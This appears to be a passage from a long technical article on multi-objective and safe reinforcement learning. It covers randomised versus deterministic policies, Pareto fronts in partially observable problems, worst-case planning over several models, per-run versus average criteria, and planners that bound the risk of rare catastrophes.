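If policy 1 is in that state 20% of the time and policy 2 is there 60% of the time, the agent reaches the halfway point by taking policy 1's action with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. A probability of 50% would land too close to policy 1, because policy 1's action keeps the agent away from the state for longer each time.

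With more than two objectives, the best compromise may lie inside a face instead of on an edge, and the agent may then have to randomise in more than one state. Luo and Pappas show that if the scalarisation rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse, the agent never needs to mix more deterministic policies than there are objectives, so two are enough when the only objectives are safety and performance.

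Luo and Pappas apply this to a sensor that reports on a moving machine over an unreliable radio link. The objectives are accurate estimates and few transmissions. Each corner of the front is a policy that transmits once a certain time has passed since the last successful update, and neighbouring corners differ by one time step in that threshold. When 30% of messages get through, one threshold stays optimal as the penalty per transmission rises from 108.7 to 178.1, an increase of more than 60%. When they instead used a penalty that rises steeply past a certain transmission rate, the best policy was to randomise between two thresholds.

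A designer who needs randomness in only one state can check whether it is tolerable there, but doesn't get to choose the state. It might be a harmless choice between two corridors or a decision about whether to open a dam's gates.

### Should chance decide about safety?

A self-driving car that randomises may behave differently in two identical situations. This makes it harder for pedestrians and other drivers to anticipate, and testers cannot reproduce its behaviour for certification. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) cites these problems, along with accountability, as reasons designers may prefer a deterministic policy even when a randomised one has better expected results. Grand-Clément adds that randomising delegates part of the decision to a random number generator. An average also doesn't show how bad single runs can be.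 The coin toss averages (5, 5), but half of the trips score zero on safety.

The best policy is harder to compute if it must be deterministic. Efficient methods can find the best randomised policy when the designer only limits expected costs. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for most common kinds of constraint. But it also shows that, for a broad class of constraints, efficient algorithms can find a deterministic policy that performs as close to the best as the designer likes. Computing time alone is therefore a weak reason to accept random behaviour.

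Some of the objections depend on when the agent randomises. A robot that randomises once, at the depot, follows a fixed policy for the rest of the trip, so testers can certify the ridge policy and the valley policy separately. Recording the random numbers makes any run reproducible, but it doesn't help a pedestrian predict what the car will do next. Neither measure resolves the objection about responsibility, because the owners can defend the odds they chose but can't give someone hurt on the ridge a reason for choosing that route on that trip.

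The timing of the coin toss also changes how much individual runs vary. Take the earlier one-state agent, which earns (3, 0) or (0, 3) at each step, with γ = 0.9. If it tosses a coin once at the start and repeats the chosen action, it ends with either (30, 0) or (0, 30). If it tosses a coin at every step, a typical run ends within about 3.4 points of 15 on each objective. Both policies have an expected value of (15, 15), so they are the same point on the Pareto front. People who dislike extreme outcomes would prefer a toss at every step, while a certifier might prefer the single toss.

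Some evidence also suggests that randomness can make learned policies safer. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trains agents only on recorded data, found that randomised policies had much better safety results than deterministic ones. The paper conjectures that a deterministic policy can commit fully to an action that the data never covered, where its estimate of the danger is wrong, while a randomised policy keeps some probability on familiar actions. This is a reason to randomise when the estimates are poor, but it doesn't show that choosing randomly between a safe policy and a dangerous one is acceptable when both are well understood.

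Another option is to randomise only during training. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses training a randomised policy under constraints and then switching the randomness off. The analysis assumes that results change smoothly with the policy's parameters or actions. This is plausible for a steering angle, where the average of two similar angles is also sensible, but it fails for the robot's choice of route, because there is no road halfway between the ridge and the valley. Switching off the randomness there returns the policy to a corner, where the robot always takes the same route.

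### Taking turns instead of tossing coins

An agent with memory can often achieve the same compromise without randomness. For example, a robot that makes daily deliveries could alternate between the ridge and the valley each day. It would average (5, 5) per trip, and its route would be predictable.

Luo and Pappas's result makes this easy for agents that run indefinitely. Where the formula calls for policy 1's action with probability 25%, the agent can instead take that action on every fourth visit to the state. The long-run averages are the same, because what happens between two consecutive visits depends only on the action taken at the earlier one. The agent only needs to count its visits to that one state.

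With discounting, taking turns works if later steps still matter enough. In the one-state example, the agent can achieve any split of the total between the two objectives exactly if γ is at least 0.5. The reward available at any step is then no larger than all the later rewards combined, so the agent can always make up for a step that went to the other objective. Below 0.5 it can't always do this, and some splits are impossible.

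Taking turns answers the objections about prediction and reproducibility better than the one about fairness. A patient who gets the riskier drug because of their place in the queue may find that as arbitrary as a coin toss. Taking turns also requires a decision that repeats. A town that faces one flood, or a patient who has one operation, has no later turn to balance the first. If the people affected also rule out a lottery, the frontier has its dent again, and a weighted sum will miss any compromise inside it.

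## What changes when the agent cannot observe the full state?

In every example so far, the agent has known which state it is in, but real agents often don't. A delivery robot's camera can't see ice under fresh snow, and a doctor sees symptoms rather than the disease. When the state is hidden, the Pareto front mostly keeps its shape, but the agent needs memory to reach the front, and the front is much harder to compute.

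### Beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has states, actions, transitions and rewards like an ordinary MDP, but the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state. The probability of each observation depends on the new state and the last action.

The agent can summarise everything it has seen and done in a belief b, which gives the probability of being in each state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

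b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × (total over all s of b(s) × P(s′ | s, a)) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum in the middle predicts where the agent is now. The first factor raises the probability of states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In a standard test problem called Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen for a growl, which it hears from the correct side 85% of the time. It starts with a 50% belief that the tiger is behind each door. One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 85%, and a second raises it to 97%. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the probability returns to 50%.

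The belief is all that the agent needs from its past, so a POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many beliefs, even with two doors.

### Two objectives at the tiger's door

The original tiger problem gives a reward of 10 for the treasure, −1 for listening and −100 for meeting the tiger. In *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs*, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015) observe that the risk of the tiger and the value of the treasure are hard to put on one scale in practice. They made a version with two objectives, one combining the treasure reward and listening penalties and the other for avoiding the tiger.

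The trade-off is easy to calculate if we remove discounting and end the problem when the agent opens a door. In the table, "a lead of two" means that the agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer growls.

| Policy | Expected treasure minus listening costs | Chance of avoiding the tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door at once | 5.0 | 50% |
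| Listen once, then open | 7.5 | 85% |
| Wait for a lead of two | 7.0 | 97.0% |
| Wait for a lead of three | 5.7 | 99.5% |

Opening a door at once is dominated, but none of the other three policies dominates another. Waiting for a lead of three is the best of the four with the original penalty of 100 for meeting the tiger, but waiting for a lead of two is slightly better if the penalty is 50.

The last two policies have to keep count of the growls. An agent that reacts only to the latest growl can listen any number of times, but when it opens a door, its chance of avoiding the tiger is never above 85%, even if it randomises. When the agent could see the state and all objectives shared the same transition probabilities, an agent that could randomise gained nothing from memory. Memory helps here because earlier observations contain information that the latest one leaves out.

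### Reusing plans across weights

A weighted sum still combines the objectives into a single reward, which gives an ordinary POMDP. The objectives can share one belief because the update formula doesn't involve rewards. A nonlinear scalarisation still doesn't produce an ordinary single-reward problem, and a strict ranking of objectives, as in lexicographic POMDPs, also needs its own methods.

Under partial observability, randomising between policies still fills in the non-convex parts of the Pareto frontier. As Roijers and colleagues note, a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights, is therefore inadequate only if the scalarisation is nonlinear and the agent may not randomise.

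The set is hard to compute. Even with a single reward, no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP exactly, and good approximations are slow. Starting from scratch for each of hundreds of weights would waste a lot of work. Roijers and colleagues designed OLSAR (optimistic linear support with alpha reuse), which chooses which weights to try and reuses earlier plans.

OLSAR stores each plan's values in a table called an α-matrix, with a row for each state and a column for each objective. Each entry is the expected total for that objective if the plan starts in that state. In the simplified Tiger problem, the plan "open the left door" has the row (0, −100) for a tiger on the left and (10, 0) for a tiger on the right. If the agent believes there is a 15% chance that the tiger is on the left, it averages the rows, weighted by its beliefs, and gets (8.5, −15).

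Ordinary planners store only the weighted total for each state, which is no use once the weights change. An α-matrix remains correct at any weights, because they don't affect what the plan achieves on each objective. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the extreme weights, with everything on one objective, in a queue, and collect a sample of beliefs that the agent might come to hold.
2. Take the weights from the queue at which a new policy could add the most. For each sampled belief, select the stored matrix that scores highest at these weights.
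3. Improve on the selected matrices with a planner that updates only at the sampled beliefs. For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best stored plan after each possible observation. It keeps the action that scores highest.
4. Record the value vector of the resulting policy at the starting belief. If it is new, find the weights at which the best known vectors now tie, called corner weights, and add them to the queue.
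5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

For example, suppose the extreme weights give the value vectors (1, 8) and (7, 2). Both score 4.5 at equal weights. The best possible weighted sum is a convex function of the weights, so at equal weights it can't be higher than the average of the scores at the two extremes, which is 7.5. An undiscovered policy could therefore score up to 3 points higher. The planner solves the problem at equal weights and finds (5, 6), which scores 5.5. The new corner weights put 1/3 and 2/3 on the first objective, and an undiscovered policy could improve the score by at most 0.67 at either. If the planner finds nothing better at these weights, the three vectors are a convex coverage set.

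As the search goes on, the corner weights get closer together, so the stored matrices need less improvement. The last few calls only confirm that nothing is missing, and they finish almost immediately.

On Tiger with two objectives, OLSAR took 0.53 seconds on average, compared with 0.87 for the same algorithm without reuse. Choosing weights at random, with reuse, left an error about a thousand times larger than OLSAR's after two seconds. With three objectives, OLSAR finished in about two seconds, and the version without reuse took ten times as long. In a maze with 20 states, OLSAR needed almost five hours, while the version without reuse had not finished after eleven. Each method had only three runs on the maze, but the difference is large.

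Nobody knows the true coverage sets for these problems, so Roijers and colleagues measured errors against longer runs of OLSAR itself. They also proved a bound on the error, which is proportional to the distance between sampled beliefs. With γ = 0.9 and rewards that range over 100 points, the bound is 10,000 times that distance, much larger than the errors of a few millionths measured on Tiger. The maze result is more discouraging, since 20 states is tiny for robotics.

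In 2011 Harold Soh and Yiannis Demiris used evolutionary methods to approximate the whole Pareto front of a POMDP. This is useful when people rule out randomising and want a compromise in a non-convex part of the front, but the methods don't guarantee how close the result is to the true front.

### When the agent doesn't know which model is true

Sometimes the agent can see its surroundings fully but doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible models, which we can picture as a robot at a door with two buttons. In the first model, button A opens the door for a total return of 1, and button B does nothing. In the second, B opens the door for a return of 4, and A does nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, so each wasted press halves the return. The two objectives are the expected returns in the two models.

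A memoryless robot does the same thing whenever it finds the door closed. If it presses A with probability x, its return in the first model satisfies V₁ = x + ½(1 − x)V₁, because after a wasted press it is back where it started. Solving this equation and the similar one for the second model gives the value vector

(2x ÷ (1 + x), 8(1 − x) ÷ (2 − x)).

A robot with memory can do better, because one failed press reveals which model is true. If it presses A and then B, it earns 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. If it presses B and then A, it earns 0.5 and 4. If it randomises between these two plans and starts with A with probability x, it earns ((1 + x) ÷ 2, 4 − 2x) on average. These points make up the whole Pareto front.

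Suppose the owners require a return of 2/3 in the first model. A memoryless robot meets this requirement with x = 1/2 and earns 2.67 in the second model, while a robot with memory meets it with x = 1/3 and earns 3.33.

This loss comes from the lack of memory, not from the weighted sum. The memoryless front bulges outward, so every policy on it is the best memoryless one for some weights. For example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the best memoryless policy is the one with x = 1/2, which has a weighted sum of 1.07, while policies with memory reach 1.2. A designer who considers only memoryless policies can find every compromise among them by tuning the weights, but policies with memory will dominate nearly all of those compromises.

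This problem is a multi-objective POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the number of the true model. That number is fixed at the start, and the robot never observes it directly. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the weighted sum

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

is the expected return of a robot that initially believes the first model with probability w₁ and the second with probability w₂. The weights therefore act as an initial belief about which model is true. After a failed press of A, the belief in the first model falls to zero, and the robot should press B from then on.

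In 1980 C. C. White and K. M. Kim used a similar construction for ordinary multi-objective problems. They assumed that one objective is the true one but the agent doesn't know which. Its observations give no information about which one it is, so the belief and the weights never change. This turns a multi-objective problem into a POMDP with one reward, but Roijers and colleagues found that it took too much computation to be practical on even the smallest problems.

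Uncertainty about the model also makes planning harder. Maximising a weighted sum is NP-hard when the objectives have different transition probabilities, even with only two equally weighted models and a finite number of steps. Grand-Clément cites several papers for hardness results of this kind, including one from 2019 by Peter Buchholz and Dimitri Scheftelowitsch. The problem is hard partly because each action both earns reward and provides evidence about the model, and the best plan has to account for both.

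### Planning for the worst model

Often nobody can say how probable each model is. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who want to protect an endangered bird species but disagree about parts of the model. In a multi-environment POMDP, each expert's model is a separate environment, and the state is hidden as well. Bovy and colleagues look for the policy with the highest return in its worst environment, so nobody has to choose weights.

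This problem is provably equivalent to a POMDP in which an adversary picks the initial belief. One algorithm for solving it uses linear programming to find the initial belief that is worst for the plans found so far, improves the plans from that belief, and repeats until the upper and lower bounds on the worst-case return are close enough.

In one set of tests, a rover had to find out which rocks were worth sampling. The robust policy's return was close to what the rover could get if it knew which environment it was in, and far above the worst result of planning for the wrong environment. But computing time rose steeply with the number of environments. On one small grid, computing the robust policy took about twice as long as solving each environment separately when there were two, 18 times as long when there were three, and 65 times as long when there were four. Some randomly generated bird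 problems with only three hidden states didn't converge within an hour.

Using the worst case still requires comparing objectives. Bovy and colleagues warn that the experts must put their rewards on the same scale, or one expert's choice of numbers can distort the policy. Likewise, the worse of a safety score and a performance score has no clear meaning until somebody decides which safety score is as bad as which performance score.

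The worst-case rule can also accept dominated policies. In the door example, the highest return a policy can guarantee in both models is 1. Pressing A and then B achieves this with (1, 2), but so does a policy that pauses after the first press and earns (1, 1), which (1, 2) dominates. Pressing B and then A earns (0.5, 4), which is Pareto-optimal, but the worst-case rule never selects it.

In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study the same problem with a fixed number of steps. The agent keeps a separate belief about the state for each environment, and rules out an environment when it receives an observation that would be impossible there. They show that randomising can raise the guaranteed return, and that the best mixture may include actions that are not best in any environment. In their example with two environments, tossing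 a coin between the best action for each guarantees a return of 0.5, while tossing a coin between two compromise actions that are best in neither guarantees 0.75.

They also prove that with n environments the agent never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies. This matches Luo and Pappas's limit for fully observed problems with n objectives, and both results come from the geometry of value vectors with n entries.

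Deciding whether a policy can guarantee a given return is PSPACE-complete. Such problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but probably take an impractical amount of time. Planning in an ordinary POMDP with a fixed number of steps is already PSPACE-complete, so extra environments don't make the problem harder by this measure. When the state is fully observed, however, adding a second environment turns an easy problem into an NP-hard one.

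Brice and colleagues also give a faster exact algorithm. It works backwards from the last step, computes the value vectors that deterministic policies can achieve, and discards dominated ones as it goes. They use the result only to find the best worst case, but the remaining vectors are the Pareto front for deterministic policies with memory, including any points in dents. On a robot navigation problem with 48 reachable states and two steps, the new algorithm took 0.02 seconds and the earlier one took 304 seconds. With six steps, the new algorithm took 15 minutes and the earlier one reached the one-hour time limit. The longest problem the new algorithm solved had seven steps.

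### When the parties disagree about the facts

The competing models may also belong to people with different goals. Suppose a dispatcher cares about speed, a safety officer cares about preventing accidents, and they disagree about how often the ridge is icy. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies which policies are Pareto-optimal when each party judges a policy by its own beliefs and goals.

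In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

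A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If the weight on Alice is between 1/3 and 2/3, it divides the cake equally, whatever the colour. If the weight is above 2/3, Alice always gets the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, Bob does. The colour could affect the choice only when the weight is exactly 1/3 or 2/3 and two options tie, and even then one of them expects no more than 20.

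Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some initial weights w₁ and w₂, it always chooses actions that maximise

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here E₁ is the first party's expected utility from now on, according to its own beliefs and given what the robot has seen. P₁ is the probability the first party would have assigned in advance to the robot's observations, given the robot's actions. E₂ and P₂ are the same for the second party. Each party's effective weight is therefore its initial weight multiplied by how well its beliefs predicted the observations. If the initial weights are equal, a red cake changes the ratio to 9:1 in Alice's favour, and she gets the whole cake.

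The proof again uses a hidden model number. The robot acts as if a coin flip with probabilities w₁ and w₂ had decided at the start whose model is true, and then updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The weighted sum still finds every Pareto-optimal policy if the designer applies it once, to whole policies, before the robot sees anything. Reapplying the original weights after each observation is a mistake. If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

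This could reduce safety. Suppose the safety officer thinks there is an 80% chance of ice each morning, independently of other mornings, while the dispatcher thinks the chance is 20%. They start with equal weights. After three mornings without ice, the dispatcher's weight is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times the officer's. The robot now almost ignores the officer's objective, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad an accident would be. The officer agreed to this policy because she expected ice, which would have moved the weights in her favour.

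It is also debatable whether people should want this kind of Pareto-optimality. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. Any one person, whatever they believe about its colour, would expect the bet to give the two of them a total utility of 30, compared with 40 for equal halves. Critch and Russell's result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, so talking won't resolve their remaining disagreement. If the dispatcher and the officer could still learn from each other, they would do better to compare evidence about the ice before choosing a policy. They would also have to keep to the agreement after the weights shifted, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that a party whose bet has gone badly may no longer want to.

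## Is average harm the right measure of safety?

The Pareto fronts so far compare policies by their expected totals, so a policy counts as safe if it is safe on average. That is reasonable when harm adds up. For example, a delivery company that wants to minimise scratched parcels over a year only needs to know the average number scratched per trip. But an average is a poor measure when a single bad run is unacceptable, because good runs don't make up for it. The average is also hard to estimate when the worst outcomes are very rare.

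### Averaging before or after judging

Suppose a customer needs the delivery robot to score at least 4 on both performance and safety. We can write this as a scalarisation u, often called a utility function, that equals 1 if both scores are at least 4 and 0 otherwise. If G is the list of total rewards from one run, there are two ways to apply u to a policy:

- Scalarised expected returns, u(E[G]): average the scores over all runs, then apply u to the averages.
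- Expected scalarised returns, E[u(G)]: apply u to the scores of each run, then average the results.

The names "average criterion" and "per-run criterion" are easier to tell apart. We assume that each route gives its listed scores on every trip, which are (10, 0) for the ridge, (4, 4) for the middle road and (0, 10) for the valley.

| Policy | Average scores | Average criterion | Per-run criterion |
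|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin between ridge and valley | (5, 5) | 1 | 0 |
| Always take the middle road | (4, 4) | 1 | 1 |

The coin toss passes on average but fails on every trip. A customer who cares about each trip should therefore want the middle road, even though the coin toss dominates it in expectation and no weighted sum selects the middle road.

Averages can also hide variation between trips on the same route. If the middle road scored 5 on safety on four trips out of five and 0 on the fifth, its average would still be 4, but one trip in five would fail.

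The two criteria always agree when u is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. They can disagree for any other u, including ones much smoother than the customer's. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions that return (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The utility is the sum of the logs of the two returns, which rewards balance. Under the average criterion, the best policy is to toss a coin between the two extreme actions, which gives a utility of log 25, compared with log 16 for the middle action. Under the per-run criterion, the middle action still gives log 16, but the coin toss gives only log 9.

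Under the per-run criterion, a coin toss between two policies scores the average of their separate scores, so it never beats the better of the two. This removes the main reason for randomising. It also answers the objection that preferring a coin toss to both of its outcomes violates the independence condition, because owners who judge each trip separately don't have that preference.

Hayes and colleagues recommend the per-run criterion when a policy will run only once or a few times, as with a patient's treatment, and the average criterion when it will run many times. In their commuter example, the average matters if the employer is flexible, because early days can compensate for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters, although the commuter travels just as often. So the number of runs alone doesn't determine which criterion to use. Each trip can matter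 even for a robot that makes thousands of them, because a pedestrian injured on one gains nothing from the others.

### Keeping track of the harm so far

The per-run criterion makes planning harder. The agent has to maximise the expected value of u(past + future). Dynamic programming requires this to split into u(past) plus u(future), but it doesn't generally do so when u is nonlinear. The best action can therefore depend on what the agent has already collected.

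The usual solution is to add the accumulated rewards to the state, along with the time step if there is a deadline or discounting. A designer can then pay the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step causes:

reward = u(total after the step) − u(total before the step)

The earlier agent tries to maximise the smaller of its two totals, and can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3), adding (4, 4) raises the smaller total from 3 to 7 and earns a reward of 4, while adding (0, 5) earns nothing. If it has collected (5, 0), adding (4, 4) earns 4 and adding (0, 5) earns 5. In both cases, the right action has the higher reward. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the final total, minus a constant. Ordinary single-reward algorithms then work without further changes, though on a larger set of states.

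Kim and colleagues used this method to train a simulated taxi from recorded data. The taxi had 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. It consistently served both groups within an episode under the per-run criterion, whereas under the average criterion it served only one group per episode and varied which one. In one situation halfway through an episode, when the taxi had already served the first group three times, the per-run policy switched to the second group, while the average-criterion policy carried on with the first.

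In a maze with three objectives, the policy trained on the average criterion had higher average returns than the policy trained on the per-run criterion, but its returns varied much more from run to run. Kim and colleagues also built objectives that apply some of the curvature to each run and some to the averages, and the resulting policies fell between these two.

An agent whose choices depend on its accumulated rewards must still have those rewards measured after training ends. Vamplew and Foale (2026) illustrate this in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* with an agent that first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses which of the two to add. Its goal is to maximise the smaller of its two totals. If it observes its first reward, it can always finish with (4, 4). Otherwise, it chooses wrongly half the time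 and ends with zero on one objective, so the smaller total averages 2.

A learned model of the rewards doesn't fully solve this. After the first step, its estimate would be the average, (2, 2), which never occurs, and the agent would still have to guess. If the agent also had an option that always returned (3, 3), that option would now be best. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise designers who expect to lose the reward signal to train the agent on the model's estimates from the start.

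This matters for safety because laboratories often measure rewards with equipment that a deployed robot lacks, such as motion-capture sensors. A robot that must keep the harm on each trip below a limit has to track that harm during the trip.

### A day, a month or a career

Someone also has to decide what counts as a run. In *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), Mertens, Alegre and colleagues use the example of toxic chemicals. A large dose can injure a worker within a day, smaller doses can add up over a month, and low doses can do damage over years. They argue that a responsible employer has to watch all three timescales at once, but that most algorithms handle only one.

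They simulated three workers sharing three tasks for 30 days. An agent trained on long-run averages protected the two more experienced workers and exposed the third to much more of the toxin. An agent trained on monthly totals rotated the tasks and kept everyone near the monthly threshold, a total dose of 400, although daily doses sometimes exceeded the limit. When the researchers multiplied the scores for all the timescales together, the agent sacrificed the third worker even more.

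The sacrifice comes from adding up the workers' scores, not from averaging over time. The monthly utility is the sum of one score per worker, which is close to 1 for a low dose, 0.5 at a dose of 400 and close to 0 for a high dose. Keeping all three workers at 400 gives a total of about 1.5. Giving the least experienced worker the most toxic task every day gives about 1.9, whether we apply the utility to each month or to the long-run average. So the agent trained on monthly totals probably didn't find its best policy. To protect them all, the employer needs a limit for each worker as well as for each timescale.

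### Comparing whole distributions

People may care about the outcome of each single run without being able to write down a utility function. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality to this case by comparing full distributions of returns.

One policy stochastically dominates another if their return distributions differ and its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that never falls when a return rises. The utility condition holds exactly when we can pair the runs of the two policies, in the right proportions, so that each run of the dominating policy is at least as good on every objective as its partner. A policy is distributionally Pareto-optimal if no other policy stochastically dominates it.

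Neither the robot's coin toss nor its middle road dominates the other in this sense. Someone who adds the two scores on each trip prefers the coin toss, by 10 to 8, while someone who looks at the lower score prefers the middle road, by 4 to 0. The middle road is therefore distributionally Pareto-optimal, although allowing coin tosses removed it from the ordinary Pareto front. Cai and colleagues prove that a policy is distributionally Pareto-optimal if it is Pareto-optimal in the ordinary sense or if it maximises the expected value of a strictly increasing utility function.

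The drawback is that this definition rules out very little. None of the three routes is at least as good as another on both scores, so no lottery over them dominates any other. Every mixture of the three is therefore distributionally Pareto-optimal, including taking the ridge on 99% of trips and the valley on the rest. The definition excludes only policies that sometimes use the badly kept path, which scores (7, 0). The owners still have to choose, and they have more options than before.

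To find such policies, Cai and colleagues used neural networks to generate 20 varied, increasing utility functions, then trained one policy for each, using the change in utility as the reward. They compared the results with those of four methods that focus on expected returns, in five simulated tasks. In one test, they drew 100 random constraints on the returns and recorded the highest probability of meeting each constraint achieved by any policy in the set.

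| Task | New method | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| MountainCar | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| FruitTree | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The new method came first in three of the five tasks on a measure that rewards high returns and penalises variation. Its large gains on Hopper and HalfCheetah are hard to interpret, because it also had much higher expected utility on the standard measure on those tasks. It may have met more constraints mainly because it learned the tasks better. On the other three tasks, its advantage was small or zero. *UC-MOA* (2025) later applied the same idea to language models.

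### Guaranteeing a minimum on every run

A distributionally Pareto-optimal policy can still have terrible runs. Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, take a stricter approach for agents that can't observe the full state. They set a threshold that the total payoff must reach on every possible run, and maximise the expected payoff among the policies that meet it. (A limit on expected cost is weaker, since it still allows single runs to exceed the limit.)

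In their example, a robot has to mine ore that is type 1 with probability 90% and type 2 otherwise. The reward for success is 100, halved for each step of delay. The robot can use a mining mode designed for one type, which works if the ore is that type and fails catastrophically if it isn't. It can also spend a step on a sensor that identifies the ore, or use a safe mode that succeeds 60% of the time and does no damage when it fails.

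| Policy | Worst payoff | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the ore is type 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Try the safe mode up to twice, then use the sensor | 6.25 | 37 |
| Try the safe mode once, then use the sensor | 12.5 | 35 |
| Use the sensor at once | 25 | 25 |

If the threshold is 5, the policy in the second row is best. The robot can't follow it by looking at its belief alone, because the safe mode fails equally often on both types and the belief stays at 90% after each failure. It also has to track how much payoff it still needs, measured in current terms:

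1. At the start it needs 5. Even if the safe mode fails, using the sensor afterwards guarantees 12.5, so the safe mode is allowed.
2. After one failure, the delay has doubled the requirement to 10. A guarantee of 12.5 is still enough.
3. After two failures it needs 20. Another attempt would guarantee only 12.5, so the robot must use the sensor now, which guarantees 25.

The best payoff that an agent can guarantee depends on which states are possible, not on how probable they are. Chatterjee and colleagues compute these guarantees in advance by assuming that every chance event has the worst possible outcome. A standard planner then maximises expected payoff using only actions that keep the guaranteed payoff at or above a threshold. This guarantee holds even if the planner's probability estimates are poor.

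The guarantee reduced the expected payoff by varying amounts in their experiments. On a task in which a rover samples rocks, the expected payoff stayed at about 15.7 for thresholds up to 6, then fell to 11.3 for thresholds above 6.5. In a hallway with traps, it fell steadily from about 7,137 to 6,161 as the threshold rose from 0 to 5,150. The planner took around a second per decision on these tasks, the larger of which had about 10,000 states.

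The guarantee covers only outcomes that the model includes. It is also impossible if every policy has even a small chance of disaster, which may be true for any robot that drives near people. The owners then have to accept some probability of disaster, and the planner has to estimate it.

### Catastrophes too rare to sample

Many planners estimate probabilities by simulating possible futures, which works badly for very rare events. Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016), in *Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences*, cite an engineering standard in which safety-critical components fail between once in 100,000 and once in a billion hours. A planner that simulates hourly decisions would need about that many samples to expect one failure.

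Their planner therefore calculates risk separately. It uses three kinds of model:

- The process model describes the whole task. The planner uses it to simulate futures and compare performance, and approximate estimates are good enough.
- The mode model tracks the system's current mode of operation, which determines which hazards are relevant.
- The risk models track the hazards that are relevant in the current mode. The planner updates them exactly instead of by sampling.

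Eastwood and colleagues' planner rejects any action whose calculated risk exceeds a limit. It also treats the remaining risk as an objective, so it can prefer a safer plan among those within the limit. The risk models must be exact or pessimistic, but the process model can be rougher because it no longer has to capture rare dangers.

They tested the planner on Cliff World, a four-by-four grid. A robot starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, with two cliff squares in between. When it leaves a square in the two middle columns, it may slip down one square. With a slip probability of 50%, 100,000 simulations were enough to find a plan that avoided the cliff, even without a risk model.

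They then reduced the slip probability to one in a million and set the acceptable risk of a fall at one in a hundred million. Without a risk model, the planner chose the shortest path, which takes five moves and runs along the cliff edge. Its risk of a fall is about one in a million, or 100 times the limit. With a risk model, the planner chose a seven-move path that stays one square further from the edge, so a single slip can't take the robot over it.

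A large penalty for falling would not have fixed the planner that had no risk model. With exact averages, it would choose the longer path once a fall counted for more than about two million moves. But the chance that any of its 100,000 simulations includes a fall is at most about 10%. If none does, the estimated average harm is zero, however large the penalty.

Cliff World shows that a sampling planner can miss a danger that a separate calculation catches, but it doesn't show that the method works when the danger is hard to describe. The designers knew where the cliff was and how often the robot slipped, and one version of their risk model took the distance to the cliff as an input. On this grid, a rule against entering the squares above the cliff would have produced the same path. Exact calculation would also have been easy with only 16 squares, so the test provides little evidence about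 larger problems.

Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that building valid risk models is an open problem. They add that it is hard to guarantee when the search will find a safe plan, so a real system may need a fallback. They also propose a rule for choosing among the plans that satisfy the limit.

Later work tries to avoid building risk models by hand. The planner that Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) describe in *ConstrainedZero* trains a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the agent's belief. If an action has an immediate failure probability p, and the network estimates a later failure probability p′, the total is

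p + (1 − p)p′.

The planner looks for the action with the highest expected reward among those whose total is below a limit. If the limit might rule out every action, the planner adjusts it during the search. Moss and colleagues report that this method reached a target level of safety on problems such as aircraft collision avoidance, without the need to tune a penalty. However, the network learns from simulated runs labelled as failures or successes, so it could still underestimate a failure too rare to appear in them.

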